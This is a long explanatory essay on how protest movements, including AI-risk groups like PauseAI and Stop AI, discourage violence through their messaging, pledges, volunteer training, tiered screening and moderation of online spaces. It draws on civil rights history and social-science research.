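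Animal rights campaigners have compared factory farming to the Holocaust. In 2003 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals toured an exhibition called "Holocaust on Your Plate", which set photographs of concentration camp prisoners beside photographs of farmed animals. Jewish organisations were outraged, and the group's president later apologised for the pain it had caused. The group did not intend to justify violence, but nearly everyone thinks it was right to fight the Nazis by force, so a listener who fully accepts the comparison has to explain why force would be wrong against factory farming.

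Extinction Rebellion has predicted mass death without accusing particular people of causing it. Roger Hallam told the BBC in August 2019 that six billion people could die this century, a figure that climate scientists disputed. That October, a spokeswoman struggled on air to justify the group's claim that billions would die. Exaggerated figures damage the group's credibility and frighten people more than the evidence warrants. But the group avoids blaming individuals, as its principles require. Its funeral processions express grief, and it directs frightened supporters' attention to a system in which nearly everyone takes part.

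Warnings about AI are also forecasts, but the industry has a few dominant companies with famous leaders. Stop AI's early slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" The group described its protests as slowing OpenAI's "attempted murder" of every living thing, which turns a forecast into an accusation of a crime already under way.

PauseAI warns of the same danger but describes the people in the AI industry differently. It says that many of them believe they are trapped in a race they cannot stop, and that some PauseAI staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. An AI researcher who reads this could change sides. Similarly, King wrote in 1957 that nonviolent resisters attack the forces of evil and not the people caught up in them.

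### The dispute over apocalyptic language about AI

Weiss-Blatt argued against this language in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, after Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner in November 2025 and accused him of assaulting a member and renouncing nonviolence. Weiss-Blatt argued that the stress of expecting the end of the world wears down people's ability to cope, and any measure begins to look like a small sacrifice. A year before his expulsion, Kirchner had said on a podcast that a criminal record does not matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". Weiss-Blatt also found a post by Guido Reichstadter from September 2024, when Stop AI was formally committed to nonviolence, which said that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportionate to the danger, many of the developers would be shot.

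After the April attack, Wes Martin also called for less "doomer rhetoric" in RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, but he noted that the accused man's writings borrowed from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people on X similarly pointed out that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster. The idea would therefore still circulate if a protest group fell silent. Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that the industry's promotional talk can also do harm, because people who keep hearing that AI is both disruptive and inevitable may become desperate.

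Lubrano warns against conflating campaigns for regulation with extremism. The extremists in Lubrano's research include insurrectionary anarchists and eco-fascists. According to the summary in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), they regard technology as a "mega-machine" and see dismantling it completely as the only solution. A group that asks for a treaty on the most powerful AI systems wants something governments can grant. If officials treated such groups as extremists, they would give frightened people a reason to think lawful protest was pointless.

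The distinction does not resolve Weiss-Blatt's worry, which is more about individuals on the edge of a movement than its official aims. In the GNET article, Jordyn Abrams places violence by people with specific fears about AI on the same scale as violence by those who want to destroy industrial society. Abrams also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association could mean that fear makes people more accepting of violence, but it could equally mean that people who already distrust those in power are more afraid of what the powerful build.

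A Gallup survey is consistent with PauseAI's argument that organised movements restrain isolated people. Maese and Ritter reported in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* that 16% of Americans think political violence is "sometimes OK", and that this view is more common among people who feel socially isolated. The survey cannot show whether joining a movement changes anyone's mind.

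Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. In the Inquirer report, he thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but said it was time to work out how to keep people from developing extremist ideas inspired by its debates. There were few cases to draw on. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported "no clear trend of AI-related violence" at that point, and nobody knows how many people have heard the same warnings and done nothing violent.

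The two sides disagree about these warnings mostly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Weiss-Blatt considers the talk of extinction misleading, so in that view the public would lose nothing if it were toned down. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is real and refuses to let speech about it be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". People who think Yudkowsky might be right have a strong reason to keep issuing the warning. But they can do so without calling researchers murderers or telling supporters that peaceful methods are finished, the claims that come closest to justifying an attack.

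### What experiments show about violent language

Nathan Kalmoe, an American political scientist, ran the best-known experiments on violent political language before the 2010 midterm elections. Participants read one of two versions of campaign advertisements that differed by a few words, with a candidate promising either to "fight" or to "work" for something. They then gave their views on statements such as the claim that physical force is sometimes the only way to stop bad government. *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) reports samples of 412 and 512 adults in two national surveys and 384 students in a third study.

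Kalmoe found that even these mild metaphors multiplied support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. In the second survey they had no significant effect on anyone else. Personality also mattered a great deal by itself. Kalmoe wrote in *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here's why* (Good Authority, 2015) that the most aggressive people were 32 points more likely to support violence than the least aggressive. People who doubted that elections make governments pay attention were 12 points more supportive than those most confident in elections.

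The 12-point gap is a correlation, but organisers should take it seriously. It suggests that telling a crowd "nobody in power will ever listen" could be riskier than telling them "we are in great danger".

Combative language may also affect who takes part. *Toward conflict or compromise?* (Kalmoe, Gubler and Wood, 2018) found in two more national experiments that violent metaphors pushed aggressive Republicans and Democrats further apart on policy. BYU Marriott's *Politicians Divide Parties with Violent Speech* puts the effect at 20 percent. Kalmoe (2017) found that such metaphors mobilised strong partisans with aggressive personalities and put off less aggressive ones. If protest movements work in the same way, a group that declares "war" on AI companies will gradually recruit more aggressive people, whom it least wants at a tense demonstration, and lose some of those who would have calmed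 them down.

People who see a group as less than human are more likely to support violence against it, even after allowing for their general aggressiveness, but this does not show whether the view or the support for violence came first. In a 1975 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, students believed they were giving electric shocks to people who made bad decisions. They chose stronger shocks after overhearing an assistant call those people "animalistic" and "rotten". Choosing a shock is closer to violent behaviour than answering a survey, although nobody received a shock and the experimenters had invited the students to give them.

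Dehumanisation may not be what drives an activist to violence, however. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found in 2017 that it made people more willing to harm others for gain but not for moral reasons. Someone who wants to punish a murderer sees the murderer as a person who knew what they were doing. A group that bans calling executives "vermin" but lets members call them "killers" may therefore be allowing the more dangerous word.

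Research on frightening messages comes mostly from health campaigns. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers, covering about 27,000 people, on topics such as smoking and vaccination. Messages designed to frighten people changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and worked better when they also assured people that they could do what the message recommended. This is a good reason for a movement to attach an action to every warning, but the studies did not test whether a frightening message without one makes anybody violent. People may be more likely to stop listening than to become violent.

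None of these studies measured attacks, and attitudes predict them poorly. Surveys overstate support for violence because some respondents answer carelessly. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, a survey of 8,248 people, found that the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% to 35.6% in a year. The share who were highly willing to commit violence themselves did not change. Political violence is so rare that an experiment with a few hundred people could not detect a change in it. The findings justify avoiding violent language, since a movement loses little by doing so, but they cannot show that a slogan caused a particular crime.

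Glorifying an attacker may do more to encourage violence than using a metaphor. *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Democrats became more supportive of violence against Republicans after police arrested Mangione over the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, even though the victim was a business executive and not a politician. This is only one study, but a group that lets members share admiring jokes about an attacker can hardly assume that any increase in support for violence will stay within one cause.

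### Checking signs and messages

According to the statement that circulated with WIRED's report, sign checks at PauseAI US protests cover anything that could "unintentionally" suggest violence. This wording lets organisers reject a sign without accusing its maker of anything. It also avoids an argument about what the maker meant, which they could not settle just before a march. Asking people to post their designs in a channel a few days earlier would avoid most disappointments, and organisers could offer spare signs to anyone whose sign is still rejected. The same check makes sense for banners, posters and images published online, where strangers may see them without the surrounding discussion.

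Vetting screens out references to blood and nooses but not despair. PauseAI therefore asks for "action over doom" in its code of conduct, and says it offers "a vision of hope" alongside its warnings because it believes a pause is achievable. Stop AI's message has also become more hopeful since its early slogans. Hope can backfire if it depends on a promise that a pause will come by a certain date. King saw supporters turn away from nonviolence when their hopes were disappointed. It is safer to base hope on things people can finish, such as a letter, a meeting with a legislator or a local vote.

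Suppose a volunteer proposes this slogan for a march:

"AI bosses are murdering our children. Stop them!"

An organiser could change it to:

"Superhuman AI could kill our children. Make it illegal to build."

The new version still warns of the danger to children, but it no longer claims that a murder is already happening, and it asks for a law instead of leaving readers to decide what "stop them" means. Some protesters will think it is too easy on the executives. A group can still criticise executives by name for their public decisions, as long as it asks for something they could do and leaves out their homes and families.

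A second proposal contains no violent words at all:

"Two years left. Politicians won't save us."

A sign checker looking for threats would pass it, though it tells the reader that peaceful methods are useless and that time is short. The organiser could suggest:

"We may have only a few years. Call your representative today."

The replacement is still alarming, but the group now admits that nobody knows the date, so it will look less foolish if two years pass without a catastrophe.

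Organisers will also need a short answer for people who ask why, if they believe all this, they are not attacking data centres. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought its argument needed a shorter version for the people most at risk, who are unlikely to read several thousand words. An AI group could say, "Because hurting people is wrong, and it wouldn't work. Only a law covering every company and country can stop this, and an attack would make that law harder to pass." An anti-abortion or animal rights group would have to drop the claim that attacks cannot prevent any of the harm, and rely more on the claim that hurting people is wrong.

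## Screening and training newcomers

Once a group has settled its rules and message, it has to get strangers to follow them under pressure. Organisers of the US civil rights movement put more work into this than anyone else in the comparison. They taught people face to face, but some of their methods would also work on a chat server.

### The Nashville workshops

James Lawson, a Methodist minister, began teaching nonviolence in Nashville, Tennessee, in the late 1950s. He had gone to prison for refusing to register for the draft and had learned about Gandhi's methods during three years in India. In *Rev. James Lawson* (1985), an interview for the documentary series *Eyes on the Prize*, he recalled holding weekly sessions through much of the autumn of 1959. Students discussed nonviolence, tried it out in their own lives, and acted out confrontations in which one of them might get slapped or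 knocked down, then discussed how that person could have responded.

Lawson wanted the abuse to be realistic. Clark and Coy's *Civil Rights, Social Movements, and Domestic Policy* (2015) describes how trainees learned to curl up to protect their organs if someone dragged them from a stool, to keep quiet when someone shouted in their faces, and then to get up and sit down again. Late in 1959 Lawson also sent them to downtown restaurants, usually in groups of no more than four, to ask for service and talk to the manager about the policy. They were not supposed to get arrested. Angeline Butler recalled in WSLS's *Nashville civil rights veterans see hope for future* (2021) that "when they asked us to leave, we actually left." Back at the workshop they described what had happened and how it felt, and then role-played something worse. This let organisers see how trainees coped with insults from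 friends before they faced violence from strangers.

Lawson did not screen students for belief in nonviolence. Diane Nash, who became one of the student leaders, thought it would not work and stayed because nobody else in town was doing anything. Marion Barry, later mayor of Washington, said in a 1967 interview included in Southern Exposure's *The Nashville Sit-ins* (1981) that he had never heard of nonviolence before the workshops and was not a pacifist. But everyone had to accept that they could not fight back. Joe Goldthreate, a student, could handle everything except being spat on, and he put up with that too because he wanted to take part. When students asked about self-defence, Lawson replied that everybody believes in it and that the question is which tools work best. He taught them to stay calm and look for options, but never promised that this would keep them from getting hurt.

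The movement soon outgrew the workshops. Lewis (1998), in *The Nashville Lunch-counter Sit-ins*, counted 124 people at the first large sit-in, on 13 February 1960, and 340 a week later. The organisers expected beatings and arrests at the sit-in of 27 February, but the night before it, hundreds of recruits had no training. John Lewis, then a seminary student and later a congressman, printed a page of rules with a friend in a seminary office. Students were not to strike back, curse, laugh out loud, block the aisles or leave their seats without their leader's permission. They were to sit straight, face the counter, stay polite, and report serious incidents to the leader.

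Nearly all of these rules are about how to act and speak. A frightened person can remember to face the counter, but would have to work out what "be nonviolent" means while someone pours ketchup on their head.

The next day white attackers knocked students off their stools and put out cigarettes on them. Police arrested 81 students and none of the attackers. Clark and Coy report that not one student fought back, though some probably had little more preparation than Lewis's page. But each store had a leader, and at the first sit-in Lewis had walked along the counter asking whether everyone was all right. Runners carried messages between the stores and the church. It seems that a group can stay nonviolent when only some of its people are thoroughly trained, provided newcomers act beside them and know whom to follow.

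### The Birmingham commitment card

According to Cornfield's *Making of a Movement* (2021), the Nashville organisers meant to prepare activists for the whole South. Lawson and two others from Nashville, James Bevel and C. T. Vivian, helped train volunteers for the 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. *Nonviolence pledge*, a page on the local history site Bhamwiki, puts the number of volunteers at more than 3,000. Few of them can have practised for nearly as long as the Nashville students, who trained for months.

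Organisers recruited at church meetings every night. In *The Birmingham Campaign*, King wrote that they sent nobody out to demonstrate "who had not convinced himself and us" that he could endure violence without retaliating. They also asked volunteers to hand over anything that could serve as a weapon. Some carried penknives in case police set dogs on them, and the organisers persuaded them to give those up.

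People who completed the training signed a commitment card, which Claremont McKenna College reproduces from King's book *Why We Can't Wait*. Signers pledged "my person and my body" to the movement and accepted ten commandments. They promised to pray and meditate on the life of Jesus every day, to be courteous to friend and foe, and to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart". They also promised to remember that the movement sought justice and reconciliation, not victory, and to follow the captain's directions on a demonstration.

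People who could not accept these terms did not march. Organisers instead gave them errands and other supporting jobs, according to SuperSummary's study guide to King's book. The card listed ten jobs to circle, including driving, typing, answering phones and cooking for volunteers. Because people could help without marching, they had less reason to sign a pledge they did not mean.

The card listed no penalties, and the organisers' main sanction was that they could refuse to send someone out. Signing also did not guarantee that a volunteer would turn up. By 1 March about 250 people had volunteered and pledged to stay in jail for at least five days. The organisers then postponed the campaign because of a mayoral election and left the city. When they returned on 2 April and spread the word quietly, about 65 people came to the meeting. Some of the others had surely changed their minds, and some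 may not have heard about the meeting. Either way, organisers should not rely on a promise from someone they have not spoken to for a month.

Other groups have adapted the card. Soulforce (1998), a US group that opposes religious prejudice against gay people, replaced Jesus with Gandhi, King "and other truth-seekers", and required everyone at its vigils to sign. A movement that recruits across many countries and faiths would have to do something similar. The Birmingham organisers could appeal to a religion that most of their volunteers shared, and *Nonviolence as Love in Action* (2020) describes how Lawson put Christian love at the centre of his teaching. A group that shares only a fear of AI would need other reasons for nonviolence.

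### Pledges in the anti-abortion movement

Operation Rescue took the signed pledge from the civil rights movement and used it with very large crowds. EWTN's *Rescue Missions*, an activist history of the clinic blockades, reports that more than 100,000 people have been involved since 1987. Participants promised to be peaceful, prayerful and nonviolent in word and deed, to obey the group's marshals, and to go limp instead of struggling if police arrested them. They also agreed that only people chosen by the organisers would talk to police, reporters and patients.

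This last promise is useful for any crowd, since one person shouting at a patient can undo the silence of a hundred others. But enforcement depended on marshals who could see what was happening. The US Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network* describes blockades in western New York at which protesters grabbed, shoved and spat at women. Some of those protesters may never have signed anything, because street blockades attract uninvited people.

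The Statement of Peace for the lawful vigils of 40 Days for Life is much more detailed. In the version from 40 Days for Life NOLA (2019), the New Orleans branch, signers promise to keep moving, stay off clinic property, stop talking if asked, and never shout at people or touch them, "even in a friendly manner". They also promise not to push the limits of the rules, a term aimed at people who stand one inch outside the property line to annoy the staff.

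Only people who sign the form are participants. A signer who speaks disrespectfully to staff or patients "immediately and completely" ends their own connection with the campaign, and if they are violent or threatening, the organisers will also notify the authorities. Because no hearing is needed, the campaign can state at once that the person no longer belongs to it. However, the form does not name anyone to decide what counts as disrespect, and someone who has supposedly left the campaign may still be standing on the pavement.

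A uniform one-page form suits a campaign as large as 40 Days for Life, which had chapters in more than 340 cities in 2017, according to its president, Shawn Carney, in TheBlaze's *40 Days for Life kicks off Lenten prayer campaign outside abortion clinics*. Some branches add their own terms. In spring 2026, volunteers in Denver had to sign up with a partner and never pray alone, according to 40 Days for Life's *Denver Campaign*. The branch made this rule for their safety, but a partner can also calm a volunteer down and be a witness if anyone accuses them of misconduct. Sign-up forms do not keep out opponents. 40 Days for Life's *We won in court* recounts that opponents once made some vigil calendars useless by booking hours they never meant to fill.

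Priests for Life, a Catholic anti-abortion organisation, excludes people for their opinions as well as their conduct. Nobody who commits, intends or "justifies in theory" violence may take part in its work. Paul Hill could have signed a promise to behave peacefully at a vigil, but he could not honestly have met this condition after he argued that people may use force to defend an unborn child. Lawson's workshops admitted doubters and changed some of their minds. The better approach probably depends on the role a person will have. A group can teach someone who wonders whether nonviolence works, but giving authority to someone who has concluded that killing is justified is a serious risk.

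### Nonviolence training and affinity groups

Extinction Rebellion's training descends from the Nashville workshops but is shorter. Before its large London protests, the group ran sessions lasting from a few hours to a day. Some people sat on the floor as if blocking a road while others played angry drivers or police officers, and trainers explained what happens after an arrest. People then formed affinity groups, in which one member usually talks to the police, another looks after everyone's welfare, and some avoid arrest so they can help the others.

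These groups provide some of the contact that a chat server lacks. Ten people who have cooked and planned together will probably notice if one of them becomes withdrawn or starts talking about revenge. But they may also talk one another into things. The group that stopped trains at Canning Town in 2019 went ahead after most of the members who commented had objected. A team that plans in private needs to share its plan early with at least one person outside the team, and a trainer can explain this when the group forms.

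A few hours of training also leaves less time to find out who panics, as one activist did at Canning Town. Lawson's students rehearsed for that kind of moment week after week. Role play teaches people how to behave during an action, but it helps them much less in choosing one.

The animal rights groups concentrate their training on the people who take the greatest risks. Direct Action Everywhere welcomes newcomers to its meetings and ordinary protests, but trains people in nonviolence and the law before they enter a farm. Animal Rising, a British group founded in 2019 as Animal Rebellion, an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion, also trains people for its disruptive protests. Police arrested 118 people when its supporters tried to stop the Grand National horse race in April 2023. Activists who climb a racecourse fence may face angry spectators within minutes, so they need more preparation, such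 as a day of role play, than people handing out leaflets.

### What AI groups ask

PauseAI US asks for less training than these groups but sets a stricter legal standard. According to the group's statement that circulated with WIRED's report, volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. A volunteer who then blocks a door in the group's name cannot claim to have misunderstood the policy.

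PauseAI also has a pledge for people at its protests, who promise to avoid aggression and to report threatening behaviour and any breach of the pledge to organisers or the authorities. Neither the Birmingham card nor the Statement of Peace includes a promise to report other people. The pledge names no penalty, but one added sentence could tell protesters who read only that page about the sanctions in the separate code of conduct.

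People can join PauseAI's global Discord server without signing anything, so a volunteer agreement would not have reached the man police arrested in April 2026. Requiring one before posting would probably not have stopped him either, since people click through such forms without reading them. His case is a better argument for having a person talk to new posters than for longer forms.

### A tiered design

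An open group can ask more of people as it gives them more power to help or harm it. Someone who controls the bank account or speaks to reporters can do far more damage than someone who only reads a channel. The following scheme combines the methods above for a lawful group that works mostly online.

| Level | What to ask | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing. | Nobody leaves, but organisers learn nothing about the readers. |
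| Posting | Accept a short set of rules, then introduce oneself. An organiser or volunteer replies. | A few people give up. Someone has to write the replies. |
| Volunteering | A one-on-one call, a signed agreement, and a practice session with other newcomers. | People who wanted only a small job may drift away. Each newcomer takes up an hour or two. |
| Organising | A real name, several months of work alongside others, two organisers who will vouch for the person, and training in calming people down. | The group grows more slowly, and organisers may favour their friends. |
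| Handling money | Everything above, with two people approving each payment and a third checking the accounts. | Payments take longer, and few people want the job. |

People who come only to a march do not fit neatly into any of these levels. Organisers can read a short pledge aloud at the start, point out the marshals, and ask volunteers to stand among the newcomers. A group that uses civil disobedience would add a full training day for anyone who risks arrest, and would not let anyone join a blockade on impulse.

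Calls should start with volunteers because calling everyone would take too long. Suppose 1,000 people join a server, 100 of them post, and 20 ask to volunteer. At 20 minutes each, calls would take more than 330 hours for everyone who joined, about 33 for everyone who posted, and less than seven for the volunteers. A group with spare hours could also offer calls to people who post often but have never met anyone, or whose messages sound hopeless.

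No study gives the share of people a group loses at each step. The Birmingham volunteers who had dropped out by April had promised to go to jail, far more than a chat group would ask. A group can measure its own losses by counting how many people start and finish each step. If half drop out between the call and the practice session, the most likely cause is that the session is too long or too long after the call. Holding it the same week would be better than canceling it.

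The screening call can be informal. An organiser can ask what brought the person to the group, who else in their life knows about their worries, and what they would do if another member talked about hurting someone. The answers may reveal confusion that a form would miss. Some people who mean harm will lie, and some harmless people will sound odd because they are nervous. If the organiser is unsure about someone, they can give that person a small task with a partner and talk to them again in a few weeks.

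The agreement itself can be short:

"I will not hurt or threaten anyone or damage property, and I will not encourage others to. I will obey the law when I act for the group. If I hear someone talk about hurting people, I will tell the safety contact the same day. If I break this agreement, two organisers may suspend me immediately. If I stop believing in it, I will tell someone and step back from my role."

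The last sentence gives volunteers who lose faith in peaceful protest a way to say so. Without it, they can only hide it or quit without explanation.

Some people will decline to sign a nonviolence pledge for practical reasons, such as an employer who forbids political commitments, and others because they doubt they can keep their temper in a crowd. Both groups can write letters or translate documents, just as the Birmingham organisers found errands for people who could not march. Anyone who declines because they want to keep the option of attacking people should get no role.

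Money needs its own access level because trust built over months of work can fail suddenly. According to Stop AI, Sam Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds. The group kept him away from the money, and requiring two people to approve each payment would make that safeguard routine.

### Whether pledges and training work

For *Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation*, Isaac, Coley, Cornfield and colleagues (2016) interviewed veterans of the Nashville movement decades later about what had prepared them. People who had been through the workshops took part in direct action more intensively and for longer, as did people with earlier experience of nonviolent protest. This supports pairing newcomers with experienced people, but the students who attended workshops every week were probably more committed to begin with. The study also didn't measure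 whether participants stayed nonviolent.

The Birmingham protests allow a cruder comparison. King, in *Freedom Now!*, recalled that demonstrators remained nonviolent when police used dogs and fire hoses, while a few untrained spectators threw rocks and bottles. After segregationists bombed the motel where he usually stayed, people leaving nearby bars fought the police and set fires, ignoring his colleagues' pleas to go home. Training may explain the difference, but so may the organisers' selection of demonstrators, and King had an interest in presenting his own people well. More worrying for an open group is that spectators affected events despite all the marchers' preparation, because most people on a public server are spectators.

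Most experiments on pledges concern ordinary behaviour. Costa, Schaffner and Prevost found in 2018 that asking young Americans to pledge to vote raised turnout by about four percentage points compared with standard reminders. Pledges about harder things do worse. In 2009 Janet Rosenbaum compared American teenagers who had pledged to abstain from sex until marriage with similar teenagers who had not. Five years after the pledge, the two groups' sexual behaviour was much the same, and 82% of those who had pledged denied it. Few people would attack anyone even without signing a pledge, so a group would need an enormous number of members to tell whether its nonviolence pledge had prevented any attacks.

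A sincere promise is also a poor guide to what someone will do after losing hope. Stokely Carmichael went to jail as a nonviolent Freedom Rider in 1961 and within a few years was a leading critic of nonviolence. He came to support armed self-defence, which is very different from attacking people, but few would have predicted the change in 1961. James Kopp joined Operation Rescue's blockades in Atlanta in 1988 and went to jail with other participants. Any nonviolence pledge he signed then may well have been sincere, but ten years later he murdered Barnett Slepian, a doctor who performed abortions.

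Long preparation might make such changes less likely. When attacks halted the Freedom Rides in 1961, the Nashville students decided to continue them. SNCC Digital Gateway's *Nashville Student Movement* notes that few others in the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee were as committed to nonviolence as Nashville's leaders. Those leaders had trained for months, but they also shared a faith and saw one another almost daily, so nobody can tell how much the workshops contributed to their commitment.

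People change, so a group learns more from talking to its members regularly than from an agreement they signed two years ago. Organisers can renew the agreement in a short conversation every six months, and sooner after a lost vote or a frightening AI release. The most useful question may be whether the person still thinks peaceful work can succeed. Someone who answers no has broken no rule, and the organiser should hear them out and keep in touch instead of removing them from a list.

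## Moderating the group's online spaces

Volunteer agreements and regular conversations reach only people who have taken on a role. Everyone else on an open server learns from moderation what the group will tolerate. Moderation here means the rules on what people may post and what organisers do when someone breaks them. PauseAI's published code of conduct and safeguarding protocol cover most of the steps but leave several decisions to whoever is on duty.

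### Posting the rules

The best evidence that posted rules work comes from r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016 and whose moderators were removing about half of all newcomers' comments. In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2019) describes pinning the rules to the top of some discussions and not others for 29 days. To keep their decisions unbiased, the moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the rules. Across 2,190 discussions and 18,264 newcomer comments, posting the rules made a newcomer's comment eight percentage points more likely to comply and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%.

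Posting the rules may have given moderators more work. Suppose that without the rules, newcomers would have written 100 comments and moderators would have removed 52. With the rules posted, newcomers would have written 170 and moderators would have removed about 75. But the number of acceptable comments would have risen from 48 to 95, which a group that needs recruits should welcome. Matias could not tell whether the rules changed how people behaved or only who chose to comment.

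Later experiments with gentler reminders found less of an effect. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to argue about politics for four weeks. In two of the communities, the researchers reminded people to stay civil and switched on Reddit's filters. Comments there were no less toxic than in the other four, although all six had little toxicity to reduce. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a simulated news feed and tested seven kinds of opening message, some about what other people do or approve of. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts.

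The results may differ because about 1,200 volunteers enforced the rules on r/science, while nobody enforced the messages in the simulated feed. If so, a pinned rule will do little on a server where members can see people break it without any response.

PauseAI spreads its rules over a general code, a protest code, a sexual harassment policy and the safeguarding protocol, and few newcomers will read all four. A group can post its five or six most important rules in the channel newcomers see first, with links to the rest. Moderators should also pin the rule on violence again whenever it is likely to matter, such as after an attack or a member's arrest.

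### Deciding what to remove

PauseAI's general code has several rules about alcohol and drugs but none about praising an attack, arguing that one would be justified, or encouraging violence without naming a target. The group's nonviolence pledge binds people only as protest participants. A moderator who removed a post admiring an arsonist would have to call it a threat, and its author could fairly reply that they had not threatened anyone.

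Extinction Rebellion applies nonviolence to "the way we communicate" as well as to its protests. Under its *Rebel Code*, the group may ask anyone who breaks its ban on verbal violence to leave, but moderators still have to decide whether a furious post about an oil executive breaks that ban.

Organisers can borrow more exact terms from the company that hosts their server. According to Discord's *Violence and Graphic Content Policy Explainer*, glorifying violence means praising or celebrating physical harm, and inciting it means organising, promoting or encouraging violent acts by others. A group could combine these definitions in a short rule:

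"Do not praise, encourage, threaten or plan violence against people or property, even as a joke. You may ask whether violence works, and an organiser will answer. You may discuss what governments should do by law."

The last sentence leaves room for arguments about enforcing a treaty.

The remaining cases are hard to judge, as a decision on the EA Forum shows. The forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Its moderators banned a user for a month over a post that asked whether murdering a meat-eater could be "ethical". Their rule covered material that advocated serious harm or that readers could easily perceive as doing so. One critic argued that philosophers routinely ask whom it would be right to kill to save others, and that a rule based on perception lets the most hostile or unstable reader determine what everyone else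 may say. Another participant preferred a flat ban on hypothetical questions about murdering recognisable kinds of people, since a writer can usually make the same point with a nonviolent example, such as leaving someone to drown. A third asked whether members could still discuss the death penalty.

A protest group loses less than a philosophy forum does by refusing questions about whether it would be ethical to kill the people responsible for what it opposes. People join a protest server to stop something, so such a question sounds more like a proposal there.

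Some worrying posts mention no violence. In 2007 someone using the name Scott Roeder commented on Operation Rescue's website, suggesting that supporters attend George Tiller's church and question its members. Two years later Roeder murdered Tiller at the church. Nobody could have predicted the murder from the comment, but a rule against sending people to an opponent's home, place of worship or children's school would have given a moderator grounds to remove it.

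### Acting quickly

PauseAI's Discord moderators monitor the server day to day and must pass safeguarding concerns to the Designated Safeguarding Contact, whose username organisers are supposed to pin where everyone can see it. If there is immediate danger, people should call the emergency services first. The group promises to remove harassment, abuse and other harmful content "promptly", but sets no deadline and does not say who moderates overnight.

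PauseAI's definition of a safeguarding concern includes someone showing distress, fear or a sudden change in behaviour. A moderator can therefore report a participant who has begun to sound hopeless as someone who may need help, before they have broken any rule.

While the contact assesses a concern, PauseAI also allows interim measures, such as restricting someone's access to certain channels or suspending them. The group says these measures "are not determinations of fault". This approach suits ambiguous posts, because moderators are less likely to leave a post up out of doubt if they can hide it now and judge it later. One workable arrangement is to let any moderator hide a post and stop its author from posting for 24 hours, but require a second moderator's agreement for anything longer. Groups with members in several time zones can share the night shifts. Discord's built-in filter can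 also block chosen words and alert the moderators, though it will also flag people quoting the news.

Public social media pages are harder to moderate because commenters have often never joined the group. When an animal rights group posts footage of a worker beating a pig, some viewers will write that someone should do the same to the worker. Facebook lets page owners hide such comments, block words or limit who can comment. Hiding a comment is quick, but the writer and their friends can still see it, so they may never learn that the group objects. It is usually better to delete it and pin one reply stating the rule. Anti-abortion sites have the same problem with open comments under news about particular doctors, and they lose little by closing comments on any story that names a doctor.

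### Explaining removals

People rarely agree that a moderator was right to remove their post. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% accepted that it was appropriate. An explanation seems to help. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, whose summary is reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explaining removals reduced the odds of later ones. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

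Explanations also affect people who merely see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied Reddit users who had commented in a discussion where a moderator explained a removal. These bystanders went on to post and interact more than similar users who had not commented in one, but the quality of their posts did not improve. The researchers had no record of what anyone read, so some bystanders may have missed the explanation.

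When moderators respond to talk of violence, a short explanation probably works best. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed about 11.8 million moderation messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each person was to carry on posting within the rules, post much less, or break the rules again. The average probability of carrying on within the rules was 88% after a formatting mistake and 77% after harmful or illegal content. Long explanations were associated with more rule-breaking, especially after harmful content, while emphatic messages with a friendly, cooperative tone were associated with less. The researchers concluded that wording can stop people who post harmful content but rarely reforms them.

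Zhou and colleagues also found that people moderated by bots complied more often than those moderated by humans, and that people who heard from an anonymous team account were the most likely to go quiet. The researchers did not assign the messages at random, and bots and humans may catch different kinds of post. Even if bots do better on average, a bot cannot notice that someone's reply sounds desperate. A group can leave spam to software and have a named person write about violence:

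"I removed your post because it praised an attack on a person, which our rules ban. You can still post here. If you think I got this wrong, you can write to the appeals contact within two weeks. If you've started to feel that nothing else will work, I'd like to talk about that."

Before sending a private message like this, moderators should check whether the recipient is a minor. Discord accepts users aged 13 and over in most countries, and PauseAI forbids adults from privately messaging a minor one-to-one unless a parent or guardian knows. It also forbids disappearing messages with minors and asks adults to use public channels where possible. A moderator who does not know someone's age can include a second adult in the conversation. If the person turns out to be a minor, PauseAI requires the moderator to report any concern about their safety immediately.

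### Warnings, suspensions and bans

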